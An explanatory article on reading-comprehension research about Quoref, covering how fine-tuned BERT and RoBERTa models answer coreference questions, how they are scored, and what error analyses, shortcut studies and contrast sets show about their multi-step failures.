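# Why fine-tuned language models struggle with multi-step questions that depend on coreference

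## What does a coreference question ask a model to do?

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given text. Some of these questions depend on coreference, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as a name and a later "she". To answer them, a reader must work out who "she" is and often take a further step, such as inferring that two people are married. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers trained many language models on such questions, especially those in a dataset named Quoref. The models scored high but still failed some of the questions that need the further step. Possible explanations include surface patterns in the datasets, gaps in what the models learned before and during their training on questions, and a limit on how many steps a network can take before answering. Judging between these explanations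 requires some knowledge of how the models produce an answer.

### How a fine-tuned model picks its answer

The models were first pretrained, meaning they learned to predict words in a large body of text before anyone gave them a particular task. BERT, a Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018), set the pattern for the period. They took about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, picked 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, blanked out most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals from the text on both sides. This gives the network some practice with coreference, since it is rewarded for guessing "she" in a sentence like "Fania packed a bag before ___ left".

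BERT is a transformer, a stack of layers in which every token has a vector (a list of numbers) and each layer updates that vector using the vectors of the other tokens. The smaller BERT has 12 layers and the larger has 24. After these updates, the vector for "she" can contain information about the person the word refers to.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained network further on examples of one task, here passages with questions and answers, and adjusts all of its parameters. The usual first task was SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a collection of 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, a stretch of text copied from the passage. This format is called extractive question answering.

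The format lets the output stage be tiny. Devlin and colleagues fed in the question and the passage as one sequence and added just two new vectors, *S* for the start of the answer and *E* for its end. In the smaller BERT each has 768 entries, which makes 1,536 new numbers on top of 110 million pretrained ones. If *T<sub>i</sub>* is the top-layer vector of token *i*, the probability that the answer starts there is

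P<sub>start</sub>(*i*) = exp(*S* · *T<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*S* · *T<sub>j</sub>*)

and the same formula with *E* gives the probability that it ends there. A candidate answer running from token *i* to token *j* gets the score *S* · *T<sub>i</sub>* + *E* · *T<sub>j</sub>*, and the model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. Training raises the log-probabilities of the correct start and the correct end.

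The model outputs only a pair of positions, so it cannot write down intermediate results. Any reasoning that a question needs must happen inside the layers before the *T* vectors are ready. Researchers call this latent reasoning, as opposed to chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

Two scores measure the result. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the predicted words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference words that are in the prediction):

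F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rajpurkar and colleagues found that human annotators disagreed over answers such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the shorter answer is the reference and the longer one is the prediction, the prediction has four words once "the" is dropped. Two of them match, so precision is 2/4, and both reference words appear in the prediction, so recall is 2/2. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, while exact match is zero. Such differences explain most of the gap between the human scores on SQuAD's test set, which are 77.0 percent for exact match and 86.8 percent for F1.

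Quoref also has questions with several answers. It scores these with the F1 variant that Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) defined in *DROP*, a dataset of questions that need counting, sorting and arithmetic. The scorer pairs predicted spans with reference spans one to one and averages the F1 of the pairs. For example, the answer to one Quoref question is five Byzantine cities, so a model that returns only "Sparta" gets 0.2. A model built to return a single span can never get an exact match on such a question.

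### Mentions, hops and bridge entities

The vocabulary for coreference comes from linguistics. In their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use a short passage about an executive named Victoria Chen, whom it later refers to as "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she". Each of these expressions is a mention. When a mention refers back to an earlier one, the earlier one is its antecedent, and all the mentions of one entity form a coreference chain. "Her" is a pronominal mention and "the 38-year-old" is a nominal one. A nominal mention often contains more information than a pronoun, in this case Chen's age, which the passage gives nowhere else.

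A hop is one step in a chain of inference, from one entity or fact to the next. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a large dataset of questions with more than one hop, such as "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader must first identify Thom Yorke and then find his birth date. Yorke is the bridge entity, which links the two hops and is not named in the question. Yang and colleagues classified a sample of the questions by hand and found that 42 percent had this form. HotpotQA takes the two facts from different Wikipedia articles, whereas in a coreference question they are usually in the same paragraph, and the reader connects them by following mentions of the same entity.

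The easiest coreference questions require linking just one expression to what it refers to. In a film plot from Quoref, Anna and Declan come upon three van thieves going through Anna's luggage, and "Declan fights them". To say whom Declan gets into a fight with, a reader only has to find the sentence about the fight and trace "them" back to the thieves.

Harder questions need a further step, and this can be of three quite different kinds.

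In a second plot, the characters nickname a toucan "Amigo". Later the authorities come for "the bird", and Liz hides "him" in her dress. The question asks which character hides in Liz's dress. To answer it, the reader must link "him" to "the bird", "the bird" to the toucan, and the toucan to its nickname. The text contains everything needed for these links except the fact that a toucan is a bird.

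**An unstated relation.** Both entities are in the passage, but the relation between them is not, and the reader has to infer it from what is there plus some general rule about the world. Jurafsky and Martin describe a small everyday case, which linguists call a bridging inference: after "I went to a superb restaurant yesterday", a reader has no trouble with "the chef", because restaurants have chefs. (The name is unfortunate. A bridging inference supplies a relation and has nothing special to do with bridge entities.)

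A passage fact is stated in the text being read, and a stored fact is one the model learned in training. Some questions require a stored fact. In SQuAD, the question "Which governing bodies have veto power?" is paired with a sentence about the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union that doesn't identify them as governing bodies. Rajpurkar and colleagues put 9.1 percent of the 192 questions they labelled in this category. In extractive question answering, a stored fact can help a model choose among the spans in the passage, but it can be the answer only if the passage contains the words.

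These categories overlap. Jurafsky and Martin give the classic example, a pair of sentences in which a city council denies demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. Changing the verb changes the antecedent from the council to the demonstrators, and readers can tell only because they know how councils and demonstrators tend to behave. The coreference link itself therefore depends on outside knowledge. A model that lacks this knowledge will get the link wrong, and the error will look like poor coreference.

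### How Quoref came about

By 2019 models were matching human scores on SQuAD, but few of its questions required connecting distant parts of a text. Only 13.6 percent of the sample that Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled involved combining sentences. *QUOREF* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) set out to build a dataset whose questions would require tracking entities. Its creators expected that coreference would be hard to explain to crowdworkers (even specialists disagree about its finer points) and that a question about coreference could still contain a clue that lets a model answer without resolving it.

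Dasigi and colleagues collected paragraphs from English Wikipedia. About 40 percent were film plots, which have many characters and therefore many pronouns to confuse, and the rest came from featured articles on art and architecture, geography, history and music. After a two-stage selection, 21 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the final set of questions. They earned $7 for ten questions, which took about twenty minutes. The researchers told them to look for phrases that refer to the same person, place or thing, and to write questions that would check whether a reader had understood this. The instructions also gave examples of bad questions, such as "Who withdrew from the race in June 2004?" for a paragraph on Barack Obama's 2004 Senate campaign. The paragraph has a sentence in which Jack Ryan "withdrew from the race in June 2004", so a reader can answer by matching words.

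To catch such questions automatically, the team ran the smaller BERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD, in the background as an adversary. The model tried to answer each question as the worker wrote it, and the worker could submit the question only if the model's answer differed from their own. Dua and colleagues had used the same method for DROP a little earlier, with an older and weaker model.

The adversary used to build Quoref removes only questions that a SQuAD-trained BERT can answer, mostly those with strong word overlap. That model can fail on a question for reasons unrelated to coreference, and the instructions warned workers that a wrong answer from the system did not make a question good. The filter also misses patterns peculiar to Quoref, which a model could learn by training on the dataset. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) concluded that high scores on Quoref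 need not reflect skill at coreference.

The finished dataset has 24,354 questions on 4,702 paragraphs, with 19,399 questions for training, 2,418 for development and 2,537 for testing. Paragraphs average a little over 380 tokens, and questions average 17. About one question in ten has an answer made of several spans.

Dasigi and colleagues then closely read 100 of the questions, which came from the training portion according to their poster. They judged that 78 percent could not be answered without resolving coreference, while the other 22 percent involved coreference but did not require it. For example, one paragraph mentions a single city, Bristol, and later has the sentence "the city was bombed". The question "Which city was bombed?" looks like a coreference question, but a model can answer it by recognising the only city name in the paragraph.

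Resolving a pronoun was necessary for 69 percent of the questions, resolving a noun phrase for 54 percent, and both for 32 percent. By these figures, 91 percent of the questions called for at least one of the two, but only 78 percent need coreference at all, so the type labels probably include some questions like the Bristol one.

Finally, 10 percent needed some form of common sense. This is the group that matters most for multi-step failures, and the estimate of its size is rough: ten questions out of a hundred is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. It is also small enough to disappear in an average. If the estimate is right, a model could fail every common-sense question in Quoref and still answer nine out of ten correctly. (No model was near that in 2019, when the best one reached an F1 of 70.5 against an estimated 93.4 for people.)

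### How does Arieh's wife die?

Dasigi and colleagues illustrate the common-sense group with a film plot about the childhood of the Israeli writer Amos Oz. In the part they print, Amos looks back on his early years "with his mother Fania and father Arieh". During the war, a friend of Fania's is "killed while hanging up laundry". Fania later becomes depressed, travels to Tel Aviv and "kills herself by overdose". The question is "How does Arieh's wife die?", and Dasigi and colleagues point out that the paragraph contains no explicit statement that Fania is Arieh's wife.

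A careful reader might get to the answer like this:

1. Arieh is the only person named in the question, so start with him. The passage introduces him as father to the same "his" whose mother is Fania, and "his" refers to Amos. That yields two passage facts: Arieh is Amos's father and Fania is Amos's mother.
2. Infer that the mother and father of one child are husband and wife. Fania is now the bridge entity. The rule is only a good bet, since parents may be divorced or may never have married, but nobody else in the passage is a plausible wife.
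3. Follow Fania through the text to the sentence about Tel Aviv, where the only mention of her is "she".
4. Recognise that killing oneself is a way of dying, and copy the span that begins at "kills" and ends at "overdose".

Step 2 supplies an unstated relation, and step 3 is an ordinary coreference link. Dasigi and colleagues note that the question concerns the chain formed by "she", "Fania" and "his mother", and that none of these is the answer. A model that resolves the whole chain perfectly therefore gets no credit unless it also links the chain to Arieh.

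None of the steps requires a stored fact about these people, although a model might have one. Quoref's paragraphs come from Wikipedia, as does much of BERT's pretraining text, so a model may have seen this plot during pretraining. For a good part of the dataset, this makes it hard to tell whether a model is using the passage or stored facts.

The passage also describes another death that a model could mistake for Fania's. The death of the mother's friend comes earlier in the text, its verb is closer to "die" than anything about an overdose, and the word "mother" appears right beside it. A model that never inferred the marriage and simply went from Arieh to the nearest death could well return "killed while hanging up laundry", which shares no word with the reference answer and scores zero. A model that inferred the marriage but lost track of "she" in the last sentence could return the same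 answer and also score zero.

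## What do fine-tuned models get wrong on Quoref?

By 2020 the best fine-tuned models had reached an F1 of about 86 on Quoref's test questions, against 93.4 for people, and the best model score was still about the same in 2023. The only direct evidence that questions like the one about Arieh's wife account for this gap is one error analysis with a single worked example. Some of the gap has other causes, such as how models return answers with several parts.

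### The scores from 2019 to 2022

Dasigi and colleagues published the first scores with the dataset. QANet, at the time the strongest published SQuAD model that used neither pretraining nor extra data, got a test F1 of 38.9. The smaller BERT got 66.4 after fine-tuning on Quoref, and the smaller XLNet, which was pretrained on about six times as much text, got 70.5. Dasigi and colleagues measured human performance by answering 400 of the test questions themselves. They are a favourable sample, since they knew what they wanted the questions to test.

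Ye, Lin and colleagues (2020) made the next large improvement in *Coreferential Reasoning Learning for Language Representation*. They fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and reached 82.1. Their own variant, CorefRoBERTa, had extra pretraining aimed at coreference and reached 82.8. They also re-ran the older models, which shows roughly where the rise from 66.4 to 82.1 came from. Adding a layer intended for pronouns and a component that predicts how many answers a question has raised the smaller BERT to 68.6, a gain of about two points. The larger BERT scored about five points higher in the same set-up, at 74.0, and RoBERTa's better pretraining added about eight more.

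Segal, Efrat and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions*, changed only the output stage. Their model labels each token as part of the answer or not, and each unbroken run of positive labels becomes one span, so it can return any number of spans. With this tagging method, the larger RoBERTa scored 86.1 without any special help with coreference. Ye and colleagues then used CorefRoBERTa in the same framework and scored 86.7.

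Huang, Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *Tracing Origins*, gave RoBERTa explicit coreference links during fine-tuning, and their best version scored 85.9. They attributed its three-point gain over CorefRoBERTa (82.8) to the coreference information. But the tagging model, which gets no such information, scores 0.3 points higher than their best version, a difference too small to mean much on 2,537 questions.

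| System | Test F1 | Test exact match | Answers with several spans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QANet | 38.9 | 34.2 | returns one span only | Dasigi and colleagues |
| BERT, smaller | 66.4 | 59.3 | returns one span only | Dasigi and colleagues |
| XLNet, smaller | 70.5 | 61.9 | returns one span only | Dasigi and colleagues |
| RoBERTa, larger | 82.1 | 75.6 | predicts the number of spans | Ye and colleagues |
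| CorefRoBERTa | 82.8 | 75.8 | predicts the number of spans | Ye and colleagues |
| RoBERTa with tagging | 86.1 | 79.7 | labels every token | Segal and colleagues |
| CorefRoBERTa with tagging | 86.7 | 80.6 | labels every token | Ye and colleagues |
| RoBERTa with coreference links | 85.9 | 79.1 | predicts the number, at most two | Huang, Zhang and Zhao |
| People | 93.4 | 86.8 | any number | Dasigi and colleagues |

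### How much of the gap was about format?

The 2019 models could return only one span, but 9.7 percent of the test questions have an answer with several, so their exact match could not exceed about 90 percent. Segal and colleagues measured the effect on the development set, where 9.1 percent of questions have such answers. On those questions, a RoBERTa limited to one span had an exact match of zero and an F1 of 37.4. Tagging, which lets the model return several spans, raised F1 to 80.0. On questions with a single answer, it made almost no difference (85.0 before, 85.4 after).

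Overall development F1 rose from 80.7 to 84.9. Questions with several answers make up 9.1% of the development set, and their F1 rose from 37.4 to 80.0, which accounts for 3.9 of the 4.2 points gained. So nearly all of the gain came from letting the model give its answer in the right form. The overall gain is larger than any from coreference-aware pretraining on the larger RoBERTa.

Even with tagging, the model loses about 15 points of F1 on the development set. Roughly 13 of them are on questions with one answer, so a better way of returning lists can't recover much more. Input length may explain part of the remaining loss. Segal and colleagues note that 30 percent of Quoref's inputs are longer than 512 tokens, the most RoBERTa can process at once. For those questions, the model never processes the whole passage in a single pass, so it may be unable to link a pronoun near the end to a name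 near the beginning.

*How Many Answers Should I Give?* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides one of the few breakdowns of Quoref scores with actual counts. It sorts the development questions by whether a reader can tell from the question alone how many answers to expect. A reader can do this for 70.5 percent of them, mostly because they ask for "the name of the person who" did something. A smaller RoBERTa with tagging got a partial-credit F1 of 84.9 on this group and 70.6 on the questions where the reader needs the passage to know. This 14-point difference is hard to interpret because the second group, besides having an uncertain number of answers, probably contains most of the questions that ask for something other than a person's name, such as "How does Arieh's wife die?"

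### Scores after 2022

In *Enhancing In-Context Learning with Answer Feedback for Multi-Span Question Answering*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (June 2023) still listed 86.7 as the best Quoref result. They tested ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5), without fine-tuning, on 500 of the development questions. Its F1 was 51.1 with instructions alone and 80.3 when the prompt also included three solved examples chosen at random from the training set. Three examples can hardly have taught the model to resolve coreference, so most of the 29-point improvement must come from the model learning what a Quoref answer looks like, for instance that it should be a bare name and not a sentence.

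*LIQUID* (2023), which describes a method for generating extra training questions whose answers are lists, reports a higher score of 88.4. This score is not comparable with those in the table because it comes from the development questions and uses a metric that pools all answer spans across the dataset instead of scoring each question and averaging. On the same questions, the larger RoBERTa with tagging has an official exact match of 79.4 but a pooled exact-match F1 of 84.2. Pooled scores also vary a lot between teams. Zhang and colleagues report an exact-match F1 of 71.6 for the smaller RoBERTa with tagging, while *LIQUID* reports 81.2 for nominally the same combination. Differences of a point or two between systems from different groups may therefore not be meaningful.

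Official Quoref scores for models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, so the published results are informative about fine-tuned models but hardly at all about current ones.

### Three errors from one model

Huang, Zhang and Zhao describe three types of error that their best model made on the development set, with an example of each. The model's exact match score there was 80.0 percent, so about 480 of its answers were not exact matches. The researchers do not state how many of these answers they read, or how many belonged to each type.

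They attribute one type of error to NeuralCoref, the separate tool that supplies the coreference links. Its F1 on the standard coreference measures is below 80 percent, so some of its links are wrong or missing. Their example is a film plot about a hearing at West Point, in which a cadet has to leave "the academy" and an attorney named Proctor later attacks "the academy and its Honor Code system". When asked "Who's honor code system does Proctor attack?", the model answered "West Point", but the reference answer is "the academy".

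West Point is the academy, but the model's answer and the reference answer share no word, so the model scores zero on both exact match and F1. Most readers would accept the model's answer, and they might even prefer it, because Quoref questions usually ask for the name behind an expression. In another example from the same researchers, the answer to a question about "he" is "Frankie". If the model found its answer by reading, it must have connected "the academy" with "West Point cadet" at the start of the plot, which is the kind of link Quoref is supposed to test. It may instead have picked the most prominent institution in the text. Either way, the example does not show that a missing link caused a wrong answer.

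It is unknown how many of the 480 are like this, but there is reason to think the number isn't trivial. When Quoref's creators answered 400 test questions, their exact match was 86.75 percent, so 53 of their answers differed in some way from the reference. There is similar evidence from SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that also has unanswerable questions. *Question: How do Large Language Models perform on the Question Answering tasks?* (Fischer, Fürst and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuned models with chat models on that dataset. The strongest open chat model tested, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had an F1 of 73.7 and an exact match of only 57.1, whereas a fine-tuned RoBERTa had 82.4 and 80.0. The chat model's exact match rose sharply when the scoring allowed eight to ten characters of difference, which suggests that many of its "wrong" answers were right ones with extra words attached.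 F1 gives partial credit for such answers but none for "West Point", where the wording is entirely different.

Another type of error occurs when the answer has more than two items, because the researchers capped the number of items at two during training. One question asks which women a character named Janine has to judge sane or crazy, and the answer is Christine, Andrea and Annie. The model returned Christine and Andrea, for an F1 of two thirds. Better reasoning could not have fixed this error, because the cap kept the model from adding a third name.

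### The Beyoncé question

Huang, Zhang and Zhao present the remaining type of error as a failure of multi-step reasoning. The passage in the example is about the making of a Beyoncé album. It opens with "a career hiatus that reignited her creativity" and only then names Beyoncé, whom the break inspired to make a record. It later mentions her "severing professional ties with father and manager Mathew Knowles". The question is "What is the last name of the person who went on a career hiatus?" The model answered "Beyoncé", but the reference answer is "Knowles".

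A reader who relies on the passage has to do the following:

1. Find the career hiatus and connect it to "her", and "her" to Beyoncé, whose name comes after the pronoun.
2. Work out whose father Mathew Knowles is. The passage has "father" without "her", so this is an easy inference from the grammar of the sentence.
3. Apply the custom that children share their father's surname. The passage does not mention it.
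4. Return the second word of "Mathew Knowles" as the answer to a question about somebody else.

Huang, Zhang and Zhao identify the second and third of these as the two tasks the model had to complete, and conclude that it does poorly on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The example is consistent with that conclusion, but about equally consistent with others.

One possible explanation is that the model found the right person, since Beyoncé is the one who went on a career hiatus, but overlooked the word "last". Zhang and colleagues observed that most Quoref questions ask for the name of a person who did something. A model trained on thousands of these could easily treat "the last name of the person" as a small variation on "the name of the person". It would then have misread the question and never reached the step that requires her father's name. One way to test this is to write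 "Beyoncé Knowles" into the passage, so that the model doesn't have to infer her surname from her father's, and ask again. If the model still answers "Beyoncé", that inference was not the obstacle. Huang, Zhang and Zhao don't report such a test.

The coreference tool may also have contributed to the error. The researchers mention, under their first type of error, that NeuralCoref failed to connect "her" with Beyoncé in this passage, so the example illustrates two types of error. The missing link seems to have had little effect, since the model did name Beyoncé. But she is also the most prominent person in the text, and the model could have chosen her for that reason alone, without connecting her to the hiatus.

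RoBERTa's pretraining text includes Wikipedia, where the name "Beyoncé Knowles" must occur many times, so the model very probably had the surname stored. If it had answered "Knowles", we couldn't have told whether it had reasoned from the father, recalled the name from pretraining, or picked the only surname in the passage. But it answered "Beyoncé", and it probably didn't fail for lack of the surname. Either the model did not apply the stored fact to the passage, or the question never triggered a search for a surname. I would guess the latter, but one answer isn't enough to tell.

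The same model also correctly answered a question that takes at least as many steps. In a plot about a wedding, a girl named Henrietta asks whether Luce can sit by her, and later Rachel, walking down the aisle, makes eye contact with Luce. The question is "Rachel makes eye contact with a woman sitting next to whom?" The reader has to go from Rachel to Luce, the bridge entity, and then to Henrietta, assuming that Luce did sit by her. The model answered "Henrietta", while CorefRoBERTa answered "Rachel". Ye and colleagues report a similar case, in which the smaller of their coreference-trained BERT models was asked whose uncle trains the asthmatic boy and correctly answered Noreen. This requires identifying the boy as Barry, Barry's teacher as Mr. Lee, and Mr. Lee as Noreen's uncle.

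Both teams chose these examples to show their models at their best, so, like the Beyoncé question, they don't show how often models get such questions right or wrong. But they are evidence against the broad claim that fine-tuned models can't manage more than one step. The passages for the Henrietta and Noreen questions supply nearly every link, whereas the Beyoncé question depends on a custom its passage never mentions. If there is a systematic weakness, it may have more to do with this kind of missing knowledge than with the number of steps.

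### Why the total score cannot settle it

Common-sense questions are only about a tenth of Quoref, so a model can fail all of them and still score high overall. A model that matched people on the other nine tenths and scored zero on the common-sense questions would score 0.9 × 93.4, or 84.1, within two points of Huang, Zhang and Zhao's model.

The calculation can also start from the total F1. Let *s* be the share of common-sense questions, *c* the model's F1 on them and *r* its F1 on the rest. The total is then *sc* + (1 − *s*)*r*. The table shows the *r* needed for a total of 85.9 if *s* is the estimated 10 percent, and if it is at either end of the margin of error.

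| Share of common-sense questions | F1 needed on the rest if the model fails all of them | F1 needed on the rest if it scores 50 on them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 90.4 | 87.8 |
| 10 percent | 95.4 | 89.9 |
| 18 percent | 104.8 (impossible) | 93.8 |

If 10 percent of the questions need common sense, a model that failed them all would have to beat the human score on the rest to reach 85.9 overall. That is unlikely, so the model probably gets at least some of them right. If the share is 5 percent, a model that failed them all would need only 90.4 on the rest, which is quite believable. A model that scored 85.9 on both kinds of question would have the same total whatever the share.

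Answering this directly would require a separate score for the common-sense questions. Dasigi and colleagues sorted only the sample they read by hand into question types, and it contains about ten common-sense questions, too few for a reliable score.

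## Do high Quoref scores show that a model resolves coreference?

Anyone who says that fine-tuned models fail at the further step assumes that they manage the step before it, such as linking "she" to Fania. A high Quoref score doesn't establish this, because a model can also reach the right name by a shortcut, a surface pattern that leads to the correct answer without the reasoning that the question's author wanted to test. Models with F1 scores around 80 probably resolve some coreference and take some shortcuts. They score far above every simple guessing rule that researchers have tried, but they lose roughly 10 to 20 points when someone edits the passages or writes new questions about them.

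### Guessing the main character

When Dasigi and colleagues released Quoref, they tested for shortcuts by training BERT and XLNet on the passages and answers without the questions. BERT reached an F1 of 29.3 on the test set and XLNet reached 28.2. The models almost always returned the entity that the passage mentions most often, which works fairly well because many Wikipedia passages are about one person or have a single protagonist. With the questions included, BERT scored 66.4 and XLNet scored 70.5, so more than half of each score depends on the question.

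The answer was the first or most frequent entity in the passage for 51 percent of the development questions that BERT answered correctly, but for only 12 percent of those it got wrong. For XLNet the figures were 48 and 11 percent.

BERT's exact match on these questions was 58.4 percent, so about 35 percent of them (0.584 × 0.51 + 0.416 × 0.12) have such a prominent entity as their answer. BERT answered about 86 percent of those questions correctly and about 44 percent of the others.

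We would expect this gap from a model that leans towards the main character, but a model that did resolve coreference would probably show some gap too. A passage often repeats its main character's name, so a pronoun that refers to that character usually has the name nearby and is easier to resolve.

Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci (2020), in *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT*, studied models fine-tuned on CoQA, a dataset in which the questions form a conversation about a text. One text is a children's story in which foods come to life and the cereal is ahead in a race in a bowl of milk. When asked who swims well, BERT answered with a human character named at the start of the story instead of the cereal. When the researchers replaced "cereal" with "Mark", BERT answered "Mark". The swap changed the kind of word that named the swimmer but not the events of the story,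 so BERT's choice must have depended partly on which words look like names of people. This is only one example, but it is stronger evidence than the error analysis of the Beyoncé question because the researchers changed the text and observed the effect.

### Five ways to answer without coreference

*Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, by Mingzhu Wu, Nafise Sadat Moosavi, Dan Roth and Iryna Gurevych, is the fullest study of shortcuts in Quoref. In one example, the plot says that Frankie "calls up his employers to tell them he wants to quit the job". The question asks for the first name of the person who wants to quit their job. The sentence that matches the question names only one person, so a model can find "Frankie" without working out who "he" is.

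They measured five such shortcuts, which they call biases:

- They picked a person's name from the passage at random and counted how often it was the answer.
- They trained a model on questions cut down to the question word, such as "who" or "which".
- They trained a model with no questions at all, much as Dasigi and colleagues had done.
- They used a sentence-comparison model to find the sentence in the passage closest in meaning to the question, and counted how often that sentence contained the answer. They call this semantic overlap.
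- They trained a model on that closest sentence instead of the whole passage, leaving out questions whose answer was elsewhere. They call this short-distance reasoning.

When they trained a model, they used the tagging model of Segal and colleagues and counted a development-set question as biased if the model answered it correctly.

For comparison, they did the same with CoNLL-2012, a collection of news, conversations and other texts in which experts have marked the coreference links. They turned the links into questions automatically. For example, a text-generating model turned "She was at Huntingdon because she needed care", where "she" is the speaker's mother, into "who was at huntingdon because she needed care?", with the answer "My mother". They also made a version that marks the pronoun in the original statement instead of asking a question. The table gives the percentage of questions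 open to each shortcut.

| Shortcut | Quoref | CoNLL-2012 as questions | CoNLL-2012 as statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random person's name | 9.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Question word only | 23.0 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| No question | 21.5 | 11.6 | 11.2 |
| Semantic overlap | 28.7 | 21.4 | 35.3 |
| Short-distance reasoning | 50.7 | 9.9 | 21.1 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise the last row, where Quoref has 50.7 percent and the generated questions have 9.9 percent. They conclude that Quoref's coreference links are much easier than those that occur naturally in text.

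The comparison between Quoref and CoNLL-2012 is weaker than it looks. The rate of semantic overlap in CoNLL-2012 doubles to 21.1 percent when the researchers keep the statements, which makes it higher than the rate in Quoref. They also removed every pair of mentions with the same wording, which makes the CoNLL-2012 questions harder than natural text. Automatically generated questions are also noisy, and noise lowers a model's score whether or not the questions contain shortcuts.

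The 50.7 percent is itself hard to interpret, because the model was trained on closest sentences but had the full passage when it was tested on the development set. Only 28.7 percent of Quoref's answers are in the closest sentence, so for at least 22 percent of all the questions, the model must have found the answer elsewhere. It may have guessed a prominent name, but it may also have linked mentions across sentences, an ability it could have picked up in pretraining. A single sentence can also contain a coreference link, as the one about Frankie does. The safer conclusion is therefore that a model can answer half of Quoref when its fine-tuning never required a link between sentences, not that half of Quoref can be answered without coreference.

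The first three rows are easier to interpret, since a model trained without questions cannot have resolved anything they refer to during training. These rows suggest that a model can answer roughly a fifth of Quoref by guessing. This is close to the 22 percent of questions that Dasigi and colleagues judged by hand not to need coreference, although the two groups of questions may not be the same. A better model may also have answered some of the guessable questions without guessing.

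### Two hundred new questions

Wu and colleagues then built a challenge set, a small test set written so that known shortcuts no longer work. They kept the passages from Quoref's development set so that a change of subject matter could not affect scores, and had a computer science student write 200 new questions about them. Each question had to connect an expression to a more informative antecedent in a different sentence (names rank above common nouns, and common nouns above pronouns). They favoured passages with many names and pronouns because these offer more wrong candidates.

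One passage is about the song "Diamonds", which entered the Canadian Hot 100 at number nine. According to a later sentence, the song "remained atop of it for four consecutive weeks". The question asks for the full name of the chart, so the reader must link "it" to the Canadian Hot 100.

The models had been fine-tuned on Quoref as usual. The tagging model's F1 fell from 84.1 on Quoref's development questions to 66.5 on the new ones, and the larger RoBERTa's fell from 79.6 to 64.4. With only 200 questions the margin of error is about six or seven points, so the falls are too large to be chance. (Extra training on converted CoNLL-2012 data later brought the tagging model back up to 73.0.)

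If shortcuts explained the fall, the models should have held up on new questions that still had a shortcut and lost ground because there were fewer of them. The short-distance model could still answer 35.4 percent of the new questions, compared with 50.7 percent of the old ones. The researchers gave the tagging model's F1 separately for the questions that the short-distance model could and could not answer:

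| Questions | Short-distance model succeeds | Short-distance model fails | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoref development set | 94.8 | 73.0 | 84.1 |
| New questions | 89.0 | 54.2 | 66.5 |

If the new questions had kept Quoref's proportion of short-distance questions, the tagging model would have scored 0.507 × 89.0 + 0.493 × 54.2, or 71.8. The smaller proportion of short-distance questions therefore accounts for about 5 of the 17.6 points lost. Most of the rest comes from the other questions, on which the score fell from 73.0 to 54.2. The new questions are harder in some way that the short-distance measure does not capture, perhaps because the links are longer or there are more candidates, as the researchers intended.

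The table also shows that the tagging model still had an F1 of 73.0 on the half of Quoref that the short-distance model could not answer. Some of that score will come from partial credit and other shortcuts, but a model that depended entirely on short-distance cues would do much worse. The 22-point gap between the two halves also overstates the effect of the shortcut. The researchers divided the questions by whether a weaker version of the same model got them right, and any such division puts the easier questions in one half.

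### Small edits that change the answer

Another way to expose a shortcut is to edit a question slightly so that its correct answer changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten datasets, including Quoref, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Researchers who knew each dataset well made small edits to questions from its test set, usually changing the answer. An original question and its edited versions form a contrast set. The researchers didn't use a model to check their questions, because the set might then reflect that particular model's weaknesses.

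In one Quoref passage, the secret agent Matt Helm must stop the villain Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". An edited version inserts "even though he is" before "armed", so the gadgets belong to Tung-Tze instead of Helm. The question is still "Who is armed with spy gadgets?", and a model that picks the main character will answer Helm both times.

The editors used four methods for Quoref:

- asking for a property of the answer instead of the answer, such as the nationality of the person who hides their identity;
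- adding a step, so that "the name of the person" becomes "the name of the father of the person";
- inserting sentences between a mention and its antecedent;
- replacing the antecedent with a less common name.

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents 700 edited Quoref questions, which form 415 contrast sets when grouped with their originals. XLNet's F1 was 70.5 on the Quoref test set and 55.4 on the edited questions. It got every question right in only 29.9 percent of the sets, counting an answer as right if its F1 was above 0.8. This percentage makes the model look worse than it is, because each set requires several correct answers. The sets contain 2.7 questions on average, so a model that got each question right 64 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get every question right in about 30 percent of them.

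Two of the four methods often add the kind of further step that the Beyoncé and Arieh questions need, so it would be useful to know which edits lowered the scores. Gardner and colleagues do not separate their Quoref scores by type of edit, but they do so for 100 edited questions from the arithmetic dataset DROP. Their model did best on questions with added reasoning steps, with an F1 of 67.5, compared with 53.2 where the edit reversed the meaning of part of the question and 47.3 where it changed the order of events. DROP is a different task, but there, an extra step was less of a problem than a change that made a familiar pattern lead to the wrong answer.

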